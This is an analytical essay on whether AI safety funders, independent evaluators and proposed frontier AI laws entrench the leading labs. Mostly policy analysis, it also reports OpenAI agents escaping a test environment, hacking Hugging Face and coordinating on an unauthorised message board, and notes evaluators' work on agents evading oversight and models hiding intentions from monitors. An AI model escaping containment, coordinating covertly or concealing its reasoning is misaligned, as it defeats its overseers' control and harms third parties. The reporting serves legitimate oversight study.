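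Former CAIP staff accept some of the blame. They say the group hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs, and that two of its founding members left early. They also think funders set too high a bar for lobbying, out of fear that clumsy campaigners would make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. By their estimate, American AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, and less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. These figures come from people who had just lost their own funding, and the figures depend on what counts as advocacy. Tax law also favours research, because Americans can't deduct gifts to non-profits that mainly lobby.

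Nothing in these accounts suggests that any donor turned CAIP down to protect its own access to a lab. There is decent evidence that donors preferred research and quiet policy work to confrontation, but the motive some insiders suspect is unproven.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy offers another explanation. He believes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will probably kill or disempower everyone if anyone builds it under conditions like today's. He wants people who share this belief to argue it loudly, but he thinks public argument has limited effect while the evidence is unclear. He credits most of the practical progress so far, such as controls on chip exports, to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. A funder with that view would give most of its money to think tanks and fellowships even if it had no connection to a lab.

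Muehlhauser also said, around the end of 2024, that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said that Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available. He saw a shortage of promising projects rather than of money. This gives some support to the conservative complaint that the donors' network is partisan, but much less to the charge of capture, since a right-of-centre group might want strict rules for the labs or none at all.

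Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, describes a tighter constraint. In a podcast summarised by TimothyTelleenLawton (2025) in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a good project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka raises money in the same field, and TimothyTelleenLawton warns that the podcast is one-sided. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but did not take part.

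If Habryka is right, caution would keep the donors from funding many groups that picket labs or insult their executives. The donors would also be wary of anything that looked like a scheme to enrich Anthropic. Politico's investigation appeared in October 2023, within the period when Habryka says the change happened, and would have given any donor a reason to avoid controversy.

### Do grantees hold back?

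Jason Green-Lowe, who directed CAIP, had helped to judge grants for homelessness services, where applicants could read how many points they would earn for each result. He found nothing similar in AI safety, and could not find out how many meetings with officials, press mentions or amended bills a funder expected for $2 million. Before publishing this criticism, he sent it to the five largest institutional funders, and he says none of their corrections affected his main point.

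The lack of written criteria makes self-censorship more likely, because a group that has to guess how a funder will judge it may well copy groups the funder already likes. Green-Lowe also looked up the professional backgrounds of the five funders' AI safety grantmakers and found that almost none had grantmaking experience outside effective altruism. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict of interest policy that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. It said these ties gave staff useful knowledge but could create conflicts.

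None of this shows that grantees stopped criticising labs. When people suggested that they had, Muehlhauser published a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised frontier labs in public. The list contained mistakes, such as including journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had not funded. Even a correct list could show only that some grantees speak freely, not how many kept quiet. An anonymous survey of grantees would be better evidence. One critic also suspected that it was riskier for a grantee to criticise Moskovitz or Good Ventures than to criticise Open Philanthropy. That is a separate problem from being unable to criticise a lab.

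In early 2026 another critic within effective altruism extended the argument to the fortunes that Anthropic's staff have promised to give away. The critic argued that employees who share a workplace, friends and a financial interest will tend to like groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's growth. A group that thinks Anthropic should stop will get less money, even if nobody means to punish it. The critic compared this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its medicines. The researchers may be honest and the medicines may work, but the institute gradually becomes less able to report that a medicine doesn't work.

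The critic accepted that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and that governments and other foundations might dilute their influence. To make the theory testable, the critic offered some predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will come to exceed 40 per cent of funding for AI safety non-profits.
- Groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
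- The budget of METR, a leading evaluator, will grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or outside the industry.

Early evidence goes against the prediction about METR. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But most of Anthropic's shareholders have not yet been able to sell their shares, so it is too early to judge the theory.

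### Who pays the evaluators?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR worked with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

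The grant in TNW's headline came from Coefficient Giving, which awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025 for research on controlling untrustworthy models and on models that pretend to share their developers' aims. This was eight months before the incident, so Coefficient can't have made the grant to influence the investigation.

The findings reflected badly on OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described agents coordinating the hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been disappointed by OpenAI's own account, which he thought showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), he was astonished at how much more the outside investigators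 revealed.

If Coefficient's funding protected the leading labs as a group, one of its largest grantees would be unlikely to help write such a report. But the report doesn't show whether the funding protects Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested, because bad publicity for OpenAI may help Anthropic, its main rival. Findings that embarrass Anthropic are a better test of that.

Coefficient's Alexander Berger defends paying for this kind of work. He told Semafor that governments move too slowly to build safeguards, and said of the labs that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also noted that the official AI safety institutes in America and Britain have struggled to keep staff. TNW worries that if the field depends more on fortunes made from AI shares, a fall in those shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny, perhaps just as labs were cutting their own safety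 spending.

METR is better protected from this than Redwood. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier labs. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient isn't among them, although the list is incomplete. The labs do give METR significant free use of their models. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, so some of Tallinn's money may have reached METR. Its published rule on donations covers lab employees but doesn't mention people who have invested in a lab.

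### The plan to put evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators such as METR the continuous access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. He cited the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. He said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

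The blogger SE Gyges replied within days in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR had. Gyges thought the proposal so inadequate that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

To support the claim about closeness, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted lab employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators were also under attack for their ties to effective altruism while the White House and others worked out how to regulate AI in a way people would trust.

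The banking comparison doesn't help Amodei much. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers that the bank can't withdraw, whereas METR's staff are at a lab by invitation. Kwak argued that even supervisors with those powers may come to see things as bankers do. Working in a lab's office every day would let evaluators see much more, but it would also give them more chance to befriend the people they are assessing.

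METR had conceded part of Gyges's argument years earlier. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Nine days after Gyges's article, Cotra (2026) took up the new proposal in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing for herself and not for METR. She argued that talk of auditing was premature because the science of how people might lose control of AI is immature and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. She wanted the evidence to be more open so that other people would not have to rely on an evaluator's private judgment.

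Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators addressed some of the criticism. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work and would publish its results. The company said evaluators should own none of its shares and should not depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still make them remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

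Gyges's objection about power still stands. Six people are few for a company with thousands of employees, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, though doing so would now attract a lot of attention. METR also doesn't quite meet Anthropic's own standard of operational independence, because it can't study an unreleased model unless the lab gives it access.

### How the rules for financial auditors compare

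Gyges argued that accountants can't audit people they have dated or lived with, and that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the same rules. American rules for auditors of listed companies are a little narrower. They treat a live-in partner like a spouse, and they restrict auditors whose close relatives oversee the client's accounts. They don't mention former partners or housemates, but an auditor with such a tie would still fail the general test if a reasonable investor would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

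| | Auditor of a US listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, through a committee of independent directors | METR's donors |
| Shares in the company | Banned for the audit team and their immediate families | Anthropic says evaluators should hold none |
| Personal ties | Some relationships disqualify the auditor | METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
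| Can the company stop the work? | It can change auditor but must announce it promptly | The arrangement is voluntary |
| Who checks the checker? | A public oversight board inspects audit firms | No equivalent body |

METR compares well with financial auditors on money, because auditors take fees from the companies they inspect and METR does not. Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. METR's weaknesses are in the other rows of the table, particularly its lack of any legal right of access to the companies it inspects.

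Auditors also have agreed accounting standards, such as rules on when a company may count a sale as revenue, and Cotra argues that evaluators have nothing comparable. Apollo Research, another evaluator, proposes a partial solution in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It wants each lab to make specific safety claims that outsiders can then confirm or refute in public. It also warns that embedded evaluators might achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if labs ignore their findings when making decisions. Its earlier *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) said that evaluators should model themselves on larger, established industries.

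### Have evaluators softened or changed their findings?

The most direct evidence of self-censorship comes from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down.

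METR then disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work, though it stood by its conclusions. It had let any company withdraw without public notice, whereas a listed company has to announce a change of auditor. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

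These omissions sound minor, and METR deserves some credit for admitting to them. The reason matters for the capture charge, because METR held back to keep the labs' cooperation, which it needed, and didn't mention any pressure from donors. A legal right to inspect the labs might solve that problem, but more money from donors without AI shares would not.

Altered findings are harder to detect, because outsiders seldom see the drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 models posed very little risk of sabotage. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had the right to check the text before publication.

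That looks suspicious, but METR said it was because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report. METR also said that Anthropic's check had not changed the review's conclusions or tone. One of the corrections supports this account. Anthropic had first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes. A reviewer who wanted to please the company could have accepted that answer, but METR asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

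METR has criticised Anthropic in later work too. In March 2026 it announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review under terms agreed before the new arrangement. They said Anthropic had asked for no redactions and that they had changed none of their conclusions.

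The most awkward finding for Anthropic came on 5 November, two weeks before its shares began trading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models had posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for the risks of AI doing AI research. A safety warning that the company may have missed is hard to present as good news, though some investors may have liked hearing that Anthropic's AI was so useful to its researchers.

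METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that important evidence was missing and to describe some of it in general terms. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

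## Would the proposed rules keep smaller companies out?

Whether a rule shuts out competitors depends on its wording, not on its supporters' motives. Suppose an AI safety law costs each company it covers $5 million a year. A covered start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 25 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 1 per cent. A company with revenue of $68 billion, slightly above the $65 billion annual pace that Kahn reported for Anthropic in August 2026, would spend less than 0.01 per cent.

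The cost of complying varies little with a company's size because much of the work doesn't grow with sales. A company has to read the law, write a safety plan, hire an auditor and set up a way to report incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Exempting smaller companies changes who carries this burden. If the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over larger rivals. The burden falls hardest on challengers just above the threshold. A company with revenue of $510 million pays the same $5 million as a competitor more than 130 times its size. That is about one per cent of its revenue, which is unlikely to ruin it but could take a fair part of its profit. A company approaching the threshold might sell itself to a larger one.

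Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also overstate the burden, because companies that train frontier models often rely on investors' money for years. A developer might earn $20 million a year while spending $400 million on AI. If compliance cost $5 million, that would be a quarter of its revenue but only 1.25 per cent of its AI spending. The share of spending is a better guide to whether the law would stop the developer from competing.

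### What compliance might cost

The $5 million is an assumption, and published estimates for simple reporting are much lower. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the Commerce Department's proposal, under President Biden's AI order, to require quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. This is about 333 hours per company, or two months' work for one person.

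Industry associations objected that this was far too low. The head of a crypto payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Rinehart asked three AI models to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He called such estimates "heroic", which is fair. But even $815,500 is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

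Rinehart's other example, California privacy rules that cover tens of thousands of businesses, shows why small companies may pay more for the same task. Officials estimated that a risk assessment would take a business's own staff 120 hours and cost $6,768. Many small businesses would have to hire a consultant instead, and at the market rate Rinehart found, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. The 17 per cent figure, which critics of regulation like to use, comes from work on the Act's early drafts. Those drafts dealt with high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of the later rules for frontier models.

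None of these estimates includes the cost of the continuous outside verification that some newer bills would require. Such a law could plausibly cost a developer $5 million a year or more.

### Does licensing entrench the leaders?

Under a licensing system, waiting for approval can cost a company more than the paperwork does. If a smaller company spends $20 million a month on staff and computing and waits six months for permission to release its first frontier model, the delay costs it $120 million. An established lab may wait just as long for its next model, but it can sell its existing one in the meantime.

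The licensing proposals of 2023 left open most of the details that would determine how much harm they did. Altman wanted a threshold but didn't give a number. The framework that senators Blumenthal and Hawley published that September would have required licences for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models in high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It had no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies. Small developers have since built models that outperform GPT-4, so a law that kept GPT-4 as its standard would now cover companies far from the frontier.

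Deborah Raji told Politico in 2023 that licensing could lock in the leading companies' advantages. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies rich enough to bear them. Both can be right, because a high threshold would exempt a small start-up but not a company that has raised a billion dollars to challenge OpenAI. That company could pay for lawyers, but licensing delays would make it harder to catch up.

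Open Philanthropy could answer that the cost of training already keeps almost everyone out, so a licence would add little to the barrier. Some economists and antitrust scholars think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market in which high fixed costs favour a single supplier. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject that view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, challengers have a real chance at the frontier, and a bad licensing rule could destroy more competition.

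Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill in 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared plans that the heads of three labs published that year. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the aviation regulator. Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one for American stockbrokers. Altman wanted an international forum that would certify companies and countries.

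Axios warned that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than the three labs, which already have the lawyers, security teams and contacts in government. Funding is a further worry in Hassabis's plan, because a body that depends on its largest members for money may adopt their existing practices as its standard. However, the plan's reviews would be voluntary at first, so a start-up could ignore them unless its customers insisted on them.

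### Where the laws draw the line

No American law yet requires a licence for frontier models. The laws states have passed mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Who must comply depends on computation, money or both. Computation is measured in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs in training.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who is covered | Heaviest duties |
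|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licensing proposals | Not enacted | Undefined "scale of capabilities" or models like GPT-4 | Permission from government |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, yearly audit, ability to shut models down, liability |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, risk assessments |
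| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enforcement from January 2027 | Same two lines as SB 53 | Same, plus registration and a fee |
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ operations; no revenue line | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties at two higher spending and revenue lines | Continuous outside verification |

SB 1047 based its threshold on the cost of training a model. This exempted developers whose training runs cost less than $100 million, but it could cover a well-funded newcomer that had not yet sold anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power and on auditors.

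SB 53 moved the main threshold to revenue. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law treats anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier developer, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large". A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a basic report when it releases the model, and must report serious incidents. These duties are light, since a company can use the model's ordinary documentation as its report, but they mean Amodei wasn't quite right when he said in a post on X in August 2026 that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold.

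Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $100 million on computing. The legislature then replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. To operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the programme's costs. The statement mostly covers who owns the company and how to contact it. This requirement is a little like a licence, but a company can meet it by filling in the form and paying, without having to persuade an official that its model is safe.

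The change from spending to revenue helps challengers, but it also means that a lab with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train one of the world's most powerful models and have only the basic duties. An earlier federal draft would have exempted such a lab entirely. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the gap in that draft the "Ilya loophole", evidently after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and raised billions for a lab with no product.

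The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, sets three levels of obligation, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report incidents. A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the previous three years, and it must then publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also have a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies are in this top level.

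These thresholds address much of the complaint about small companies. If the $20 million start-up from the first example really spent $400 million a year on AI, it would reach the middle level within three years, and at that level $5 million would be a nuisance. It would not face the most expensive duty until it had grown enormously. The penalties, however, would be harder on small companies. At up to $1 million per violation per day, a company with $20 million in revenue could lose a year's revenue in 20 days, while the same fines would barely affect the largest labs.

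A compute threshold that exempts start-ups today may cover them later. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁵ about $14 million, and newer chips do the work more cheaply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models above 10²⁵ operations early that year, and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

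The EU's threshold covers smaller developers than the American ones do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to carry "systemic risk", so its developer can contest this, but doing so also costs money.

David Sacks raised the same problem in October 2026, writing that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If he described the draft correctly, it fits poorly with Amodei's statement two months earlier that Anthropic designs its proposals to help smaller competitors. The effect would depend on whether the draft also has a revenue or spending threshold, since a compute threshold alone would burden start-ups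 within a few years.

Legislators can deal with this by updating the threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further in one respect, because it allows the responsible official to raise the thresholds but gives no power to lower them. A regulator who wanted to please the big labs could leave the thresholds unchanged as computing became cheaper, but could not lower them to cover those labs' rivals.

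### Open-weight models and the companies that build on them

A law can hurt start-ups it exempts if it discourages other companies from publishing their models, and counting the exempt companies doesn't measure this harm. Many small companies adapt open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own and don't want to depend on a frontier lab's prices. If the large developers stop publishing weights, these start-ups will have to rent models from the companies they hoped to compete with.

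The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* puts restrictions on open source first among the ways it says Amodei would crush his competition. It compares the restrictions to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came out alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and he wanted the government to be able to block models that fail.

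Such a test sets the same requirements for open and closed models, but it would be harder to pass with an open-weight model. A lab that sells access to a closed model can monitor customers, block dangerous requests and fix faults after release. Once a lab has published the weights, users can remove the safeguards and the lab can't withdraw the model. The extra difficulty for open models may be justified when a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but it would still give companies with closed models a commercial advantage, whether or not they had lobbied for the test.

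Liability raises a similar difficulty. The commentator Erick Erickson argued in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that audits are a fixed cost, which large companies absorb easily, whereas liability grows with what a product does. He thought Amodei had avoided liability because it would cost Anthropic money. This is a good argument for choosing liability over audits when a company sells access to its own model, but it works badly for open weights. The publisher earns little or nothing from each copy, can't see how people use it, and might have to pay for the worst use anybody finds, so a cautious legal department would tell the company to stop publishing.

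SB 1047 raised this fear in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't help cause a catastrophe, including through versions that other people had modified. The final text softened the effect. Developers didn't have to be able to shut down copies they didn't control, and a company that adapted someone else's model took over responsibility as its developer only after spending more than $10 million on the adaptation.

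The newer laws restrict open release less, because they mainly require disclosure. The FRONTIER Act gives publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer who opens a previously closed model may have to reassess the risks and publish a new report. That takes some time but doesn't prevent the release. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill is much stricter, because it counts open-source release as deployment and forbids deployment until the developer has complied.

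The FRONTIER Act has a drafting problem that could matter more to start-ups. Its threshold counts both a model's original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a large company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a start-up spends $50,000 adapting it to read medical records. On one reading, the start-up has now trained a frontier model and must file a report for each release, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. On another, only the start-up's own computing counts, so it has no such obligation. The second reading is more sensible, but the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's $10 million cutoff to confirm it, and the lowest level has no revenue test that would exempt the start-up.

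In his August post, Amodei supported testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. That would spare most of the models start-ups use now. But Erickson estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a rule for models "close" to the frontier could soon include the most useful open ones.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Critics of AI rules often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a warning. The regulation governs how organisations handle personal data, and economists have studied what happened to competition after it took effect in May 2018.

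In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the suppliers' market became 17 per cent more concentrated by the usual index. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

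*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, covered 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The economists concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. These effects are large, but a count of apps treats a torch app and a serious competitor as equal.

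The GDPR studies are good evidence that rules can hurt small companies without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence about SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because the GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including one-person app developers. The American frontier laws apply only to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The GDPR is more comparable to a law that would make every company using AI carry out risk assessments, which resembles what some critics of catastrophic-risk rules prefer.

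Part of the website study does apply to AI. The small suppliers lost business because their customers chose to drop them. A website that feared a fine could reduce its risk by keeping Google and dropping a little-known company. A hospital or bank choosing an AI system might likewise prefer a lab with an official audit to an exempt start-up without one. The start-up could volunteer for an audit, but it would then have to pay a cost from which the law had exempted it.

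### Agreements to slow down

The rules discussed so far raise competitors' costs. An agreement on how fast companies may improve their models could restrict competition more directly, by fixing their current ranking. Amodei proposed such an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wanted outside evaluators placed inside the labs first. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would later seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. He argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are advanced enough for safety research on them to be useful.

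The effect on rivals depends on who has to slow down. Using Erickson's estimate of a four-month gap, a challenger would catch up in eight months if an agreement halved only the leader's speed. If it halved everyone's speed, the challenger would need eight months instead of four to reach the leader's current position, and the leader would still be ahead. The leader could use the extra time to sign up customers.

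Amodei has described both results. In August he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would hold back the very best models but not those catching up, which would hurt the leading labs' business. In the September essay he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The two statements are compatible if the second meant that no lab would lose ground to a competitor that refused to slow down. But a lab that keeps its commercial advantage does little to help its challengers, and the text of an agreement would have to settle the difference.

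In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, should have so much power over the pace. The leading labs could also profit from a slowdown that left their ranking unchanged, because each would need to spend less on training to keep its place, much as companies that fix prices gain from an end to expensive competition.

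American courts are therefore suspicious of such agreements under antitrust law. They condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they had a good purpose, and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argued that fear of prosecution could discourage labs from useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing. An article in Lawfare suggested that the government issue guidance promising to judge genuine safety research by the rule of reason. Such cooperation needn't change any company's place in the market. An agreement to release better models more slowly is harder to defend, and in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) Felstead considered how antitrust law might prevent one.

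Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that the plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down unless other labs did too.

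Executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything, which is a difficulty for the lawsuit. The lawsuit also alleges a different harm from the capture charge. The plaintiffs are customers who want better products, whereas a start-up might welcome slower improvements to Claude. The plaintiffs say they do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Most of their complaint would therefore not apply to a pace that the government sets openly, but such a pace could still preserve the current ranking of companies if the leading ones wrote its terms.

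An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Senator Hawley, who had once proposed licensing, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history out of the antitrust laws to collaborate. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation instead, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors. The speed limits would bind only the leading companies, because only they are able to attempt this.

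OpenAI's proposal, which TNW reported at the end of November, would put the limit on capability. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that any lab wanting to pass a limit first show adequate safeguards. The limit should help challengers at first, since the leaders would have to stop there while others caught up. But somebody would have to decide whether a lab's safeguards were adequate, and a lab with a large safety staff and years of records would find it easier to prove they were than a newcomer with an equally good model.

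OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in December that labs could easily game it, that it misses much of what makes a model capable, and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. If he is right, a challenger could match the leaders' perplexity while the leaders kept improving in ways the limit didn't cover.

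## Do the companies and the funded groups want the same laws?

If safety groups serve the labs, knowingly or not, the two should usually support the same bills. The labs should also prefer strict bills to mild ones, because strict rules do more to keep out competitors. Letters to legislators and requests for amendments are the best evidence of what a company wants, since a company can praise regulation in general without committing to any specific rule.

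| Measure | Safety groups | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other large companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | Some campaigned for it | Proposed it | Jack Clark opposed it | Microsoft for, IBM against a new agency | Not enacted |
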